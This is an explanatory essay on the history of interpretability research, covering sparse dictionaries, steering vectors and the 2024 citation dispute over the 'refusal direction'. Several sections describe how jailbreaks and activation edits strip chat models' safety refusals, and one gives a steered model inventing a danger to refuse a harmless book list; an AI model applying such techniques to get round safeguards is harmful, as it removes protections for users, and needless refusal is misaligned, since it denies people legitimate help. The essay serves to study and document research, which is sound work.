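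The group sorted the factors by the layers in which they were most active. Those that peaked early usually picked out one sense of a word, such as "left" meaning departed. Those that peaked later responded to patterns across several words, such as a measurement followed by its conversion in parentheses, or the span of years that names a football season. A few were more abstract, including one that responded to any phrase that repeated an earlier one and another that responded to the opening of a biography. One factor they listed responded to the possessive "'s", and two years later Cunningham and colleagues chose an apostrophe feature as their main example.

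To check the word senses, they used a single factor's coefficient in layer 4 to predict whether each "left" in a collection of text labelled by part of speech was a verb. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech and 94.1% for an older tagger. This is impressive for one coefficient from a dictionary that wasn't trained on grammar, though the test covers only one word.

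For the longer patterns, Yun and colleagues took the 200 words on which a factor was most active in each layer and counted how many fitted the factor's description. The share for unit conversions was 0% in layers 4 and 6, 64.5% in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10, so the model seems to assemble the pattern gradually. To reduce what they called "cherry-picking" bias, they built a website where readers could look up factors.

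They also wrote test sentences for a factor they had labelled "consecutive adjectives". The coefficient was 9.5 on an album review that called the songs "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun", and 0 on an unrelated sentence. The group took the tests as confirmation of the label. But the coefficient was 7.8 after they removed three of the four adjectives, and only 6.2 after they replaced all four with neutral words such as "smooth" and "electronic". A factor for consecutive adjectives should have had a higher coefficient with four neutral adjectives than with one enthusiastic one. This factor seems to have responded at least partly to the enthusiastic language of reviews.

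The group's label "past tense" has a similar problem. All 15 texts listed for that factor are about someone reviewing, ranking or releasing something, mostly songs and albums. Cunningham and colleagues' automated scoring would probably have given the label a low score, because a model relying on it would predict activity on every past-tense verb.

### What the autoencoders added

| | Yun and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
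|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Residual stream, several layers pooled | Mainly residual stream, one layer at a time | MLP layer |
| Directions per dimension | About 0.7 | 0.5 to 8 | 1 to 256 |
| Finding the coefficients | 1,000 rounds of FISTA | One pass through an encoder | One pass through an encoder |
| Activations used in training | About 40 million | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Comparison with other directions | Informal | Automated scores for four alternatives | Blind and automated scores for neurons |
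| Tests that change the model's activations | None | Yes | Yes |

The size of the dictionary matters most for the theory. Yun's group wrote that a dictionary "typically" has more directions than dimensions, but they released 532 factors, fewer than BERT's 768 dimensions, so Bricken and colleagues described the dictionary as undercomplete. An undercomplete dictionary can't undo superposition. In the triangle from the first section, where three features share two dimensions, it could have only one direction. Yun's group used "superposition" in their title 18 months before Anthropic's paper, but they meant only that an activation is a sum of directions.

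Dictionary size had much less effect on whether the directions were interpretable. Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries with half as many directions as dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones, though the larger ones reconstructed more of each activation. Anthropic's smallest dictionary, with exactly as many directions as the layer had neurons, had recognisable features for base64 and for text in capitals. Yun's group could therefore find interpretable directions without an overcomplete dictionary, and the 2023 teams were not the first to find such directions.

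Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic methods but preferred a trained encoder for two reasons. An encoder can process billions of activations, and they worried that iterative methods are "too strong" and might recover features that the model itself can't access. Iterative methods correct their estimates over many rounds, which a transformer doesn't do before using an activation. An encoder is built much like one of the model's own MLP layers, so a feature it can detect is probably one the model can detect too. This argument is sensible, but they offered it as a concern, not as an experimental finding.

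Despite the gap in dates, Yun's 200,000 batches of 200, or 40 million activations, fall within the range that Cunningham and colleagues used. But each of Cunningham and colleagues' training runs took less than an hour, though on a much newer GPU, and runs that short let a group try dozens of settings.

The causal tests are probably the most important addition. Yun's group observed BERT but never altered a factor to see whether the model's predictions changed, so their evidence can't distinguish a direction that BERT uses from one that merely accompanies certain kinds of text. The 2023 teams switched features off and measured the effect, which gave them some evidence about the model's computation.

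Both teams cited the earlier paper. Cunningham and colleagues called their approach "similar" to it in their introduction, and Bricken and colleagues gave it one sentence. Both teams fell short of Hendrycks's rule that the closest earlier work deserves the fullest comparison. Cunningham and colleagues tested their features against four alternatives, but not against the method most like theirs. Comparing FISTA with a trained encoder on the same Pythia activations would have shown how much the encoder gained or lost.

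Both teams therefore knew of Yun's paper by the time they published, though it is unclear when either first read it. Conjecture might have gained the most from it. In December 2022, 21 months after Yun's group had published a readable dictionary for BERT, Conjecture's researchers could not tell whether their own dictionary for a small language model contained anything real.

At least one outsider treated the 2021 paper as the obvious place to start. In *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, a blogger described adapting Yun's code to run on GPT-style models and fit dictionaries after each attention block. The blogger called Yun's work the most promising so far in mechanistic interpretability, but lacked the computing power to train a dictionary. The post is undated, but it mentions EleutherAI's Pythia models, introduced in the spring of 2023, and says Anthropic's public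 results were limited to toy models, which stopped being true on 4 October. The blogger must have written it between those dates, while both teams were working on their papers or had just finished. The post doesn't mention Conjecture's report or the replications on LessWrong, so researchers outside the forums could miss closely related work too.

Yun and colleagues cited the word-embedding papers and modestly described their contribution as using "this simple method" on transformers.

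### Steering before 2023

Steering relies on a subtraction that was already part of word-embedding arithmetic, which Tomas Mikolov and co-authors made famous in 2013. If two words differ mainly in one respect, subtracting one word's vector from the other's gives a vector that represents that difference. But the result of the arithmetic is only a point in space, and the researcher looks up the nearest word.

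Image researchers took the next step in 2016. Anders Larsen and co-authors, and separately Tom White, worked with models that turn a vector into a picture of a face. They averaged the vectors for smiling faces, subtracted the average for faces that weren't smiling, and added the difference to the vector for a new face, which then smiled. Rimsky's group did the same calculation on Llama 2 seven years later. Averaging can't remove a difference found throughout the examples. Women smiled more often than men in White's photographs, so taking away a smile also made a face look more male. He corrected for this by balancing the data.

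The main difference is where the vector goes. In these image models, the vector is the entire input to the part that draws the picture, and training encourages similar vectors to produce similar pictures. Turner's group edited a language model partway through its computation, at a point nobody had designed for editing. They showed that the same crude edits work there too, which the smiling-face results gave little reason to expect. The 2024 version of their paper cites Mikolov, Larsen and White.

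In 2018 Been Kim and co-authors introduced concept activation vectors, which they used to explain image classifiers. A user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, along with some random pictures. A linear classifier then learns to separate their activations at one layer, and the direction v in which it separates them stands for the concept. To find out whether stripes matter when the network recognises zebras, the researchers measured how the zebra score f responds to a tiny push along v from a zebra picture's activation h:

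S = (f(h + εv) − f(h)) / ε, for very small ε

Kim's group then reported the share of zebra pictures for which S was positive. The formula describes activation steering with a coefficient close to zero. Kim's group had the direction, the addition and a measure of the effect five years before Li's group trained probes on attention heads. Kim's group didn't add enough of the direction to change the network's behaviour, because they wanted to explain its decisions, not control them. Turner and colleagues don't discuss concept activation vectors in their related work section. This is a real omission, but a forgivable one given the difference in purpose.

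Turner's group named the Plug and Play Language Model, which Sumanth Dathathri and co-authors published in 2020, as an early antecedent in language models. The method uses a separate classifier, such as one for positive sentiment, to work out how to shift the model's activations as it writes. It needs a trained classifier for each attribute and new calculations throughout the text, whereas Turner's group computed a vector once and reused it.

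The closest predecessor is the work of Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, which appeared a year before Turner's post. They wanted to know whether a model already contains what it needs to write any given sentence. Starting with a target sentence and a small version of GPT-2 whose weights they kept fixed, Subramani and colleagues searched by gradient descent for the vector z that made the sentence most likely:

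maximise log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the sentence. They tried adding the vector z at the embedding layer, after the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer, just before the final output step, and at combinations of these. With a good z, the model reproduced the sentence almost perfectly. They concluded that fixed models "can be effectively controlled through their latent steering space".

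In an experiment especially close to Turner's later work, Subramani's group averaged the steering vectors for positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for negative ones, and added the difference to another review's vector to change its sentiment. Turner's post was therefore not the first to use steering vectors in a language model, or the first to use a difference between them. The earlier paper doesn't contradict the post's narrower claim to have steered a language model without optimisation, because Subramani's group had to run gradient descent for every sentence before averaging the vectors. Turner's two-prompt method took seconds and could steer a model towards a topic without the user first choosing the sentences it should write.

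Turner and colleagues credited Subramani's group with the term "steering vector" in their abstract, and in the body of the paper they explained how the two methods differ. They also cited the earlier finding that middle layers work best, although their own wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers. Steinhardt was right that the ideas were well explored, but he saw the nearest precedent in image models. Subramani's earlier paper supports his case better, because it describes steering a language model by adding vectors to its activations.

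## The refusal direction: what did the authors owe to earlier work?

Turner and colleagues named their closest predecessor in their abstract, but when Arditi and colleagues announced the refusal direction in a forum post on 27 April 2024, they included no related work section. Zou and co-authors had published a similar experiment six months earlier, and Zou and Hendrycks complained in the comments that the post repeated it and had to cite it. The argument that followed confused two questions: whether the groups had found the same thing, and whether the post should have mentioned the earlier work even if they hadn't.

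### Refusal before April 2024

Nina Rimsky tried to control refusal in the summer of 2023, as a MATS participant, some months before her group's steering paper. In a forum post, *red teaming language models via activation engineering*, she proposed testing a model's safety training by changing its activations instead of searching for prompts that get around it. She reasoned that if a small change to the activations brings out a behaviour, an unusual prompt probably could too. She made a "refusal" vector from questions that each had one answer declining and one complying, and used it to steer Llama 2 Chat away from refusing. The model normally replies that it is only an AI and has no preferences, but when steered it wrote that it loved eating cereal and wanted to take over the world. Rimsky gave examples but no refusal rates, and some of the steered text was barely coherent. She later described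 the method as an early variant that "reduces coherence too much to be useful".

That October, in section 6.2 of *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou's group studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to obey requests it should refuse. They tested whether jailbreaks work by making the model mistake harmful requests for safe ones. They used 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions to extract a direction for harmfulness from Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. The direction sorted new instructions into harmful and harmless with over 90% accuracy, even when they added jailbreaks and the model obeyed many of the harmful instructions. They concluded that the model still detected the harm and that "other factors must account for" its compliance.

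They then strengthened this direction to make the model refuse more, and tested the result on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. One version always added the vector, while the other added it conditionally, so that refusals depended more on how the model itself classified each instruction.

| Intervention | Harmless instructions followed, no jailbreak | Harmful instructions refused, hand-written jailbreak | Harmful instructions refused, automated jailbreak |
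|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 65% | 16% |
| Vector always added | 86% | 78% | 81% |
| Vector applied conditionally | 88% | 84% | 83% |

Every intervention in section 6.2 pushes the model towards refusal, but one in the preceding section, on emotions, had the opposite effect. When Zou's group shifted Llama 2 Chat's activations towards happiness, its compliance with a set of harmful requests rose from 0% to 100%, while shifting them towards sadness made no difference. Neither side seems to have mentioned the happiness result in the thread, though it was the paper's clearest evidence that changing activations can stop a model from refusing.

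A third group studied safety prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model to avoid harmful content. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to generate pairs of harmful and harmless questions, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge, then checked them and kept 100 of each kind. Eight chat models mostly distinguished the two kinds without a safety prompt. Adding one moved the models' representations of both kinds in a direction in which refusals were more common, but did little to sharpen the distinction. Zheng and colleagues estimated this direction from how often each question drew a refusal in 20 attempts, and a separate direction for harmfulness. They used both to train better safety prompts, which cut compliance with one set of harmful requests from 10.3% to 1.4%. They posted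 the work in January 2024. It covers more models than section 6.2, but they never added a direction to the activations or erased one from them.

Arditi and Oscar Obeso had also published on refusal in a 2023 forum post on Llama 2, which came out of a project Rimsky supervised. They were looking for a circuit, a small set of components that carries out a task. They found six attention heads whose activity was enough to make the model refuse any request, even one for a pie recipe. But switching the heads off did not stop the model from refusing harmful requests, so Arditi concluded that they were sufficient for refusal but not necessary.

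They learned little more from the circuit, so they looked for directions instead. In their April post, they reported a direction that controlled refusal in chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they added this direction, Gemma 7B refused to list five books about machine learning, on the grounds that the subject "can be used for malicious purposes".

### The argument in the comments

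In his first comment, which Hendrycks posted for him, Zou said that section 6.2 of his paper "shows exactly this". He also pointed to a demonstration in the paper's code repository, in which his group had used a similar vector to bypass a model's refusal.

Arditi answered that his team had drawn inspiration from representation engineering and had examined section 6.2 carefully before writing, but considered their own result "quite distinct". He argued that Zou's group had measured harmfulness rather than refusal, as their own jailbreak test showed. They had made one model refuse more, which Arditi agreed was easy and not new. His team's main result was that they could consistently stop refusals while the model kept writing sensibly, which section 6.2 did not cover. He hadn't known about the demonstration, which covered one prompt on one model. His team had tried the same approach informally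 but could not get it to work consistently.

Zou disagreed, arguing that getting past a refusal was "merely adding a negative sign" and that either experiment showed that a single direction can mediate refusal, the claim in the post's title. He added that researchers generally regard knowingly leaving out the most closely related experiments as plagiarism or citation misconduct, though he conceded that norms for blog posts are weaker. According to Hendrycks, the project's senior researcher had discussed the representation engineering paper with him months earlier, and Arditi had discussed it with Zou.

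Zou's first comment did not ask for a citation until an unmarked edit, made after Arditi had replied, added the sentence "This should be cited". The edit made the dispute worse, because Arditi's defence against a charge of duplication now read like a refusal to cite. Arditi pointed this out on 30 April, and one commenter called the edit bad faith. Another, who knew all of the post's authors, thought both sides were assuming bad faith. This commenter said Zou and Hendrycks had improved the post and deserved an acknowledgement instead of downvotes, but were wrong to call the results the same, because trying new set-ups on larger models is "valuable original work".

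### Was it the same result?

Rimsky gave the most detailed answer. She believed her own 2023 post was the earliest work on using this kind of intervention to change refusal, and she listed six ways the new post went beyond both that work and representation engineering. Hendrycks called the list inaccurate and answered it point by point.

| What Rimsky considered new | Hendrycks's answer |
|---|---|
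| Removes refusal fully with much less damage to the model's writing | The paper and the demonstration show coherent models |
| Studies erasing a direction as an alternative to subtracting it | His group tried erasing and found no substantial benefit |
| Compares ways of choosing the example prompts | His group also used harmful and harmless instructions |
| Intervenes throughout the model, not in one place | His group also intervened in several layers |
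| Tests many models | The general approach worked on many models |
| Builds the change into the weights | The paper includes weight editing too |

Most of these answers show that Zou's group had used an ingredient somewhere in a long paper on many subjects. Rimsky accepted that, but asked whether they had done it to remove refusal in particular. She had worked on the problem and found that refusal was easy to reduce but hard to remove without exactly the right technique. On the last point, she reread the paper and found only fine-tuning, which changes weights in a different way.

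Rimsky said in the thread that she was not in the research group, which was true at the time, but she did have a stake in the dispute. The post's authors thanked her for conversations and review, and traced the project back to the work she had supervised. By June she was a co-author of the preprint. Hendrycks had a stake too. Several of the points they disputed can be checked.

The claim about coherence was weakly supported in April. One reader said that a few sample texts can't show that a model has kept its abilities, and doubted that Zou's group had shown it either. Another ran a quick test in which a modified Llama 3 predicted text slightly better than the original, but the two copies had been compressed by different amounts, which also affects the score. Arditi promised proper measurements, and the June preprint has them. Arditi and colleagues took the largest model in each of five families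 and compared its scores on three common tests of knowledge and reasoning before and after the intervention. No score changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, the test Li's group had used, all five models lost between 1 and 3.5 points. Rimsky's first point therefore holds, though the evidence for it came seven weeks after the argument.

Zou also argued that erasing a direction is a case of adding one with a particular coefficient. That is true for any one activation, but the coefficient has to change with the input, and a fixed steering vector can't do that. In the friendliness example from the discussion of steering, subtracting the vector (2, 0) from the activations (2, 3) and (0, 3) gives (0, 3) and (−2, 3), while erasing friendliness gives (0, 3) both times. The difference could still have been unimportant in practice, as Hendrycks thought. He had written that he looked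 forward to any results suggesting a strong improvement. In the preprint, Arditi and colleagues report that erasing disturbed the models' text predictions less than methods based on adding a vector.

Even if adding a direction makes a model refuse, subtracting it may not stop refusals, because the model may be able to refuse without it. In 2023, Arditi and Obeso had found attention heads that could cause refusal but that the model didn't need in order to refuse. Subtraction also had a mixed record. Arditi and Obeso had got Llama 2 past refusals by subtracting the average signal from those heads, and Zou's demonstration worked on the one prompt it used. But Rimsky's group reported in December 2023 that their refusal vector shifted multiple-choice answers both towards and away from refusal, yet was ineffective at getting past refusals in ordinary text. Anyone who had read Zou's and Rimsky's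 papers in early 2024 would have had no good reason to assume that subtraction worked reliably.

The two groups' results overlapped. Zou's group had shown that a direction could raise refusal in one model, and had a hint that it could also lower it. Arditi's group showed both effects in a wide range of models and measured the side effects. The general idea of a refusal vector was older than either result and was Rimsky's, if she recalls the literature correctly. Rimsky, who had the best claim to have been first, nonetheless argued that the new post was original.

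### Did the post have to cite it?

The two sides ended up agreeing on this question. Arditi and colleagues added a related work section on 28 April, the day after posting. The next day Arditi wrote that the team had always planned to include one in the paper, but that "overlooking this section for the blog post is my mistake". He also removed the post's "Citing this work" section to make clear that the post was an informal write-up. This met Hendrycks's condition that authors who ask for citations must cite others. Arditi later called the request for a citation highly reasonable, but he continued to dispute what he called the serious allegation that the work was "exactly the same" as representation engineering.

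On X, Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, agreed that the earlier paper was "highly relevant" and promised to cite it. Hendrycks replied that this resolved the matter, provided the coverage was fair.

The new section was fair, even generous. In it, Arditi and colleagues described the harmfulness experiment that Zou's group had reported in section 6.2, and wrote that it "overlaps significantly" with their own results on causing refusal, though Zou's group had not reported bypassing refusal. They also credited representation engineering with the argument that studying representations may be more productive than studying circuits. That is a substantial debt, since their own project had made progress only after they gave up on the circuit.

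In the June preprint, Arditi and colleagues cited Zou's paper many times, for contrasting pairs of prompts, for the harmfulness direction and for the general practice of adding vectors. But when they discussed earlier work on refusal, they described only how Zou's group had identified harmfulness. They left out that Zou's group had used the direction to make a model refuse more, which was the overlap they had acknowledged in April. They kept Nanda's promise to cite the paper, but Hendrycks had also asked them to acknowledge the similarities, and the preprint did so less fully than the amended post.

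Arditi and colleagues corrected this in the revision of 30 October 2024, shortly before the NeurIPS conference. They added Zou's intervention and some earlier steering work by Wang and Shu. They also restored the post's caveat that the direction might really stand for "harm" or "danger", which was missing from the preprint's list of limitations. The book refusal makes this plausible, because Gemma invented a danger to justify declining, but it is weak evidence, since chat models learn to give such reasons whenever they refuse.

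The claim of novelty also became stronger before publication. When a reader asked in April whether the version of the edit that changes a model's weights was new, Arditi replied "Not sure if it's new" and called it a nice trick. He also referred readers to earlier research by Nora Belrose and co-authors on erasing concepts. In their NeurIPS abstract, Arditi and colleagues call the resulting method "novel". Both descriptions can be true, because a known operation can have a new use, but Arditi's comment is more informative about where the idea came from.

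The case for citing section 6.2 in the original post was very strong, mainly because Arditi said his team had read the section closely to make sure their finding was different. Readers needed the same information to judge the finding, and most would not have known where to look. Hendrycks noticed that the post did discuss less closely related earlier work, on truth directions and on undoing safety training by fine-tuning. He thought this selection made the advance look larger than it was, and he was right about the effect, whatever the reason for the selection.

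The charge of misconduct was much weaker. The post was openly a preview of a paper, and its authors added the missing discussion within a day. They could hardly have hidden a debt to a well-known paper that they had discussed with its authors. If Zou and Hendrycks had asked only for a citation, they would probably have got it without an argument. Instead, they began by claiming that the results were identical, which Arditi could reasonably reject, and that dispute drew attention away from the citation for about a day.

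### One direction or many

The title of the post and the paper can mean either that each model has a direction that controls refusal or that each has only one such direction. In the preprint, Arditi and colleagues described their work as "more of an existence proof", which supports only the first meaning. Many readers took away the second, and later research has mostly counted against it.

Wollschläger and co-authors challenged the idea of a single refusal direction in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). Instead of averaging activations, they trained a direction by gradient descent, on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Adding the trained direction to a model's activations on harmless requests caused refusal more effectively than adding the averaged one. This supports a remark in the April post that a better method might find a cleaner direction.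 They also found families of directions that control refusal, which they called concept cones. A cone contains every positive combination of a few basic directions, so it has infinitely many members, and the averaged direction is one of many that work. Counting the separate mechanisms is harder, because two directions at right angles can still affect each other through the later layers.

Zhao and co-authors returned to the distinction between harm and refusal in a 2025 paper. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, they found one direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and another for refusal just after it. Intervening on each direction showed that the two are separable. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

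This supports Arditi's reading of section 6.2, that Zou's group had been measuring something other than refusal. It may also explain why the groups got different results with jailbreaks. Zou's harmfulness direction still classified instructions correctly, whereas Arditi's refusal direction became much weaker when his team added a jailbreak to a harmful request. In the 2024 thread, Arditi had already reported that the direction weakened only in the text after the instruction. Within the instruction, it was as strong as before, because these models read from left to right and the jailbreak came later. Both groups had built their directions from harmful and harmless instructions, so where they took the measurements may matter as much as how they built the directions. However, the tests used different models and measures, and nobody in the thread compared the directions under the same conditions.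 Of the three groups, Zheng and colleagues seem to have had the clearest picture. They had estimated separate directions for harmfulness and refusal before the dispute began.

Some results favour the simpler account. In *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, researchers translated harmful and harmless prompts into 14 languages and found that the refusal direction transferred between them. It would not have transferred if it reflected only English phrasing.

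The evidence in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) is mixed. Its authors compared 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals on safety grounds, refusals because a request lacked necessary information, and refusals because it was beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the directions for safety and content rules were closer to one another than to the rest. Yet adding any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, including how often it wrongly refused harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. The authors looked for the reason with sparse autoencoders, and found a core of features common to all the kinds and other features specific to each. When they erased a direction instead of adding it, other components of refusal remained.

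## Which date counts, and what conferences call concurrent work

The main conferences have written rules about dates, but these are narrower than Hendrycks's convention of going by a full paper's arXiv date. They set how recent another group's paper must be for referees not to penalize a submission that leaves it out. Conferences call papers that recent "concurrent" or "contemporaneous".

### The written rules

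In 2023 NeurIPS treated papers that appeared less than two months before its submission deadline as concurrent and did not require authors to compare their results with them. NeurIPS (2024) kept the same rule. Preprints counted the same as conference and journal papers, so a preprint posted three months before the deadline was prior work. The area chair, who oversees the referees for a submission, settled doubtful cases, including which date counted as the publication date.

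NeurIPS (2026) replaced the two-month window with a fixed date, 1 March 2026, which is between two and three months before the May deadline. The new rule is also stricter, because authors should still cite and discuss concurrent papers and run comparisons where they can. Any paper that influenced a submission counts as prior work, however recent.

ICLR had a window twice as long but used the date of peer-reviewed publication. For the 2023 and 2024 conferences, ICLR excused authors from comparing their work with papers published in the four months before the deadline, which for 2024 meant 28 May to 28 September 2023. The guides for both years added that authors "may be excused for not knowing" about papers that were only on arXiv. The 2025 guide still said "four months" but gave dates only three months apart, 1 July and 1 October 2024, so a paper published in June 2024 was concurrent by the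 wording but not by the dates. ICLR (2026) shortened the window to two months and told reviewers that they can't reject a submission for not including a comparison with an arXiv paper, though it strongly encourages authors to cite the preprints they know about.

ICML has changed its policy most often. ICML's *Reviewer Tutorial* (2022) set a window of one month. The ICML (2023) call for papers and the ICML (2023) and ICML (2024) reviewer pages have no rule on other groups' recent work. ICML (2025) then adopted four months, citing the practice of ICLR and of AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics. ICML (2026) cut this to two months. For papers that have not yet been peer-reviewed, ICML tells referees to follow the best practices of the subfield, which gives them little guidance here because the subfield disagrees about what those practices are.

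Since 2018, the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which publish many papers on language models, have not required authors to make detailed comparisons with work that appeared less than three months before the submission deadline, whether or not it was refereed. Authors should still cite concurrent work where they can, and they must credit anything that influenced them. If they miss a preprint, reviewers give them the benefit of the doubt. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system these conferences share, tells reviewers that a missing reference is a fault only if the work came out at least three months before the deadline, and that putting a paper on arXiv is not the same as publishing it.

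| Conference | Window in 2023–24 | Current window | Do unrefereed preprints count as prior work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Two months | Since 1 March 2026 | Yes |
| ICLR | Four months | Two months | Authors need not compare with them |
| ICML | None on the reviewer pages | Two months | Depends on the subfield |
| ACL venues | Three months | Three months | Yes, with some leniency |

None of these rules on concurrent work mentions blog or forum posts. ACL comes closest by asking authors to consider relevant work "regardless of when and how that work was presented to the community". NeurIPS mentions personal websites and social media, but only to say that posting a preprint there won't lead to rejection.

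ACL also used to have a rule against something like the arms race that Hendrycks feared. Until January 2024, authors could not post or update a preprint under their own names from a month before the deadline until the decision. The ban on updates was meant to stop "flag planting", or posting a placeholder early and filling it in later.

### The three cases by the calendar

The rules count back from a submission deadline, so they don't apply directly to the gap between two publications. To compare the cases, we can suppose each later group submitted its paper to a conference on the day its work came out. Two of the groups published on a forum first, so their work has two possible starting dates. Arditi's group, which came second in its pair, also published on a forum first.

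In the steering work, Turner's post appeared on 13 May 2023, Li's preprint on 6 June, Turner's preprint on 20 August and Zou's on 2 October. Cunningham's group described its results on the forum in early July 2023, two months before its preprint.

| Earlier and later group | Dates used | Gap in days | Two-month rule | Three-month rule | Four-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Bricken | Forum post | About 90 | Prior | Borderline | Concurrent |
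| Cunningham, Bricken | Preprint | 19 | Concurrent | Concurrent | Concurrent |
| Turner, Li | Forum post | 24 | Concurrent | Concurrent | Concurrent |
| Li, Turner | Preprint | 75 | Prior | Concurrent | Concurrent |
| Turner, Zou | Forum post | 142 | Prior | Prior | Prior |
| Turner, Zou | Preprint | 43 | Concurrent | Concurrent | Concurrent |
| Zou, Arditi | Forum post | 208 | Prior | Prior | Prior |
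| Zou, Arditi | Preprint | 259 | Prior | Prior | Prior |

The table has no column for ICLR's rule because the result would be the same in every row. None of the earlier works had passed peer review when the later one came out, so ICLR would not have required a comparison.

The choice of date matters most for steering, where it reverses the order of Turner and Li. Turner's group published its forum post 24 days before Li's preprint, but its own preprint came 75 days after Li's. Under a two-month rule that ignored forum posts, Turner's group would have had to compare its work with Li's, even though it had described the method first. Li's paper appeared at NeurIPS 2023, which had a deadline of 17 May, four days after Turner's post. That deadline is better evidence than the preprint dates that the two groups worked independently.

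The choice of date also determines whether Turner's and Zou's papers count as concurrent. By the forum date, Turner's work was nearly five months old when Zou's group published, which put it outside every conference's window for concurrent work. By the arXiv date, the two papers were concurrent. The convention that Hendrycks defended in May therefore favoured a paper he co-wrote in October, though he is very unlikely to have planned this.

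The autoencoder preprint and Anthropic's article came out 19 days apart, which is within every window. Conjecture's interim report came out on 13 December 2022, 295 days before Anthropic's article, so it was prior work by any of these windows if forum posts count at all. Both later teams credited it.

Neither date helps Arditi's group. Its paper appeared at NeurIPS 2024, for which ServiceNow AI Research's *Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), 2024* (2024) gives a submission deadline of 22 May. Zou's preprint was 233 days old by then. The conference's rule therefore made the preprint prior work for the paper, regardless of how much credit the April forum post should have given it.

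### What the rules leave open

These rules exist to make reviewing fair. Authors need time to read a new paper and run experiments against it, and a referee shouldn't reject their work because they lacked that time. The windows are estimates of how much time is reasonable, so they can change from year to year. If two papers came out ten weeks apart, the later one on the day of an ICML deadline, the earlier one would have been prior work in 2022, concurrent in 2025 and prior work again in 2026. A historian can't use these rules to decide which group deserves credit for the idea.

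Concurrency windows are also a poor guide to independence. In its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML tells authors and referees to treat work inside the window as independent unless the two papers share an author. This is sensible for most teams who don't know each other, but the autoencoder teams published 19 days apart after months of contact, and members of each had read the other's draft. ICML, NeurIPS and ACL all require authors to cite publications that significantly influenced them, but referees would struggle to enforce this because submissions are anonymous and NeurIPS asks authors to leave out acknowledgements until the paper is accepted. Most of the evidence of contact between the autoencoder teams comes from their acknowledgements.

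In 2023 and 2024, ICLR excused authors who didn't know about a preprint. That excuse would not have covered Arditi's group, who had read the relevant section of Zou's paper closely, or Zou's group, which included someone who had spent days arguing about Turner's post.

The conferences' policies only partly support Hendrycks's convention. NeurIPS and ACL take preprints into account, but ICLR doesn't require authors to compare their work with preprints. None of the four conferences sets a minimum length for a paper to count or gives priority to whoever posted on arXiv first.

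### Function vectors and task vectors

Two academic groups published their findings much closer together than any pair in the table. Both studied in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", a good model writes "slow" without being told to give opposites. Both groups found that the model condenses the examples into something like a single vector. Inserting this vector into a run without any examples makes the model do the same task.

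Eric Todd and co-authors, in David Bau's group at Northeastern University, posted *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* on 23 October 2023. Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson, at Tel Aviv University and Google, posted *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* the next day. Their task vectors are activations, not the differences between weights that Ilharco and colleagues call task vectors.

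Hendel's method is the simpler one. The researchers run the model on some examples followed by an unrelated query, and save the residual stream at the final arrow, partway through the layers. They call the saved vector θ. Then they run the model on a new query with no examples, such as "big →", and overwrite the activation h at the arrow:

h′ = θ

The word "big" is still available to the model, because later layers can read it from its own position in the text. Hendel's group tried this on 18 tasks, including translation and naming capitals, and it preserved roughly 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples in the prompt. When the prompt's examples showed one task and θ came from another, the model mostly performed the task θ came from.

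Todd's group wanted to know which parts of the model carry the task. For each attention head, they averaged the output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then gave the model prompts in which they had shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. Substituting one head's average at a time, they measured how much more likely the model became to give the right answer. A small number of heads had most of the effect, and the function vector v is the sum of the averages ā for those heads:

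v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + āₖ

h′ = h + v

For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that both groups studied, k was 10.

For example, suppose one dimension of an activation stands for the task and another for everything else stored at that position. The new query alone gives (0, 3). Replacing this with a saved θ of (2, 1) brings in the task but also overwrites the 3 with whatever the unrelated query left behind. Adding a function vector of (2, 0) gives (2, 3), which brings in the task and keeps the rest. Real vectors are not this clean, but when Todd's group added theirs to the activations for ordinary sentences that looked nothing like a list of word pairs, the model often still did the task.

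Todd's group also tried adding an average of the whole residual stream, which is closer to θ, and found that it worked much less well when the prompt had no examples. Hendel's group overwrote the activation instead of adding to it, so this isn't quite a test of their method. The papers differ mainly in what they explain. Hendel's group split in-context learning into two stages, compressing the examples and applying the result, while Todd's group identified the heads that do much of the compressing.

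The conference deadlines again make independence likely. Todd's paper appeared at ICLR 2024, so the group had submitted it by 28 September 2023, almost four weeks before either preprint. Hendel's had already been through review at EMNLP, one of the ACL conferences, when the preprints appeared, so the first versions could hardly have discussed each other. Todd's group cited Hendel's paper in the later version of its own. Hendel's group had little chance to cite Todd's, because the final EMNLP version was due at about the time the preprints came out. There seems to have been no public dispute.

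### Two large autoencoders

Half a year later, two of the companies with the most computing power published work on scaling sparse autoencoders 16 days apart. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, appeared on 21 May 2024, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, appeared on 6 June. Both teams wanted to know whether the method used on small models in 2023 would work on a commercial one.

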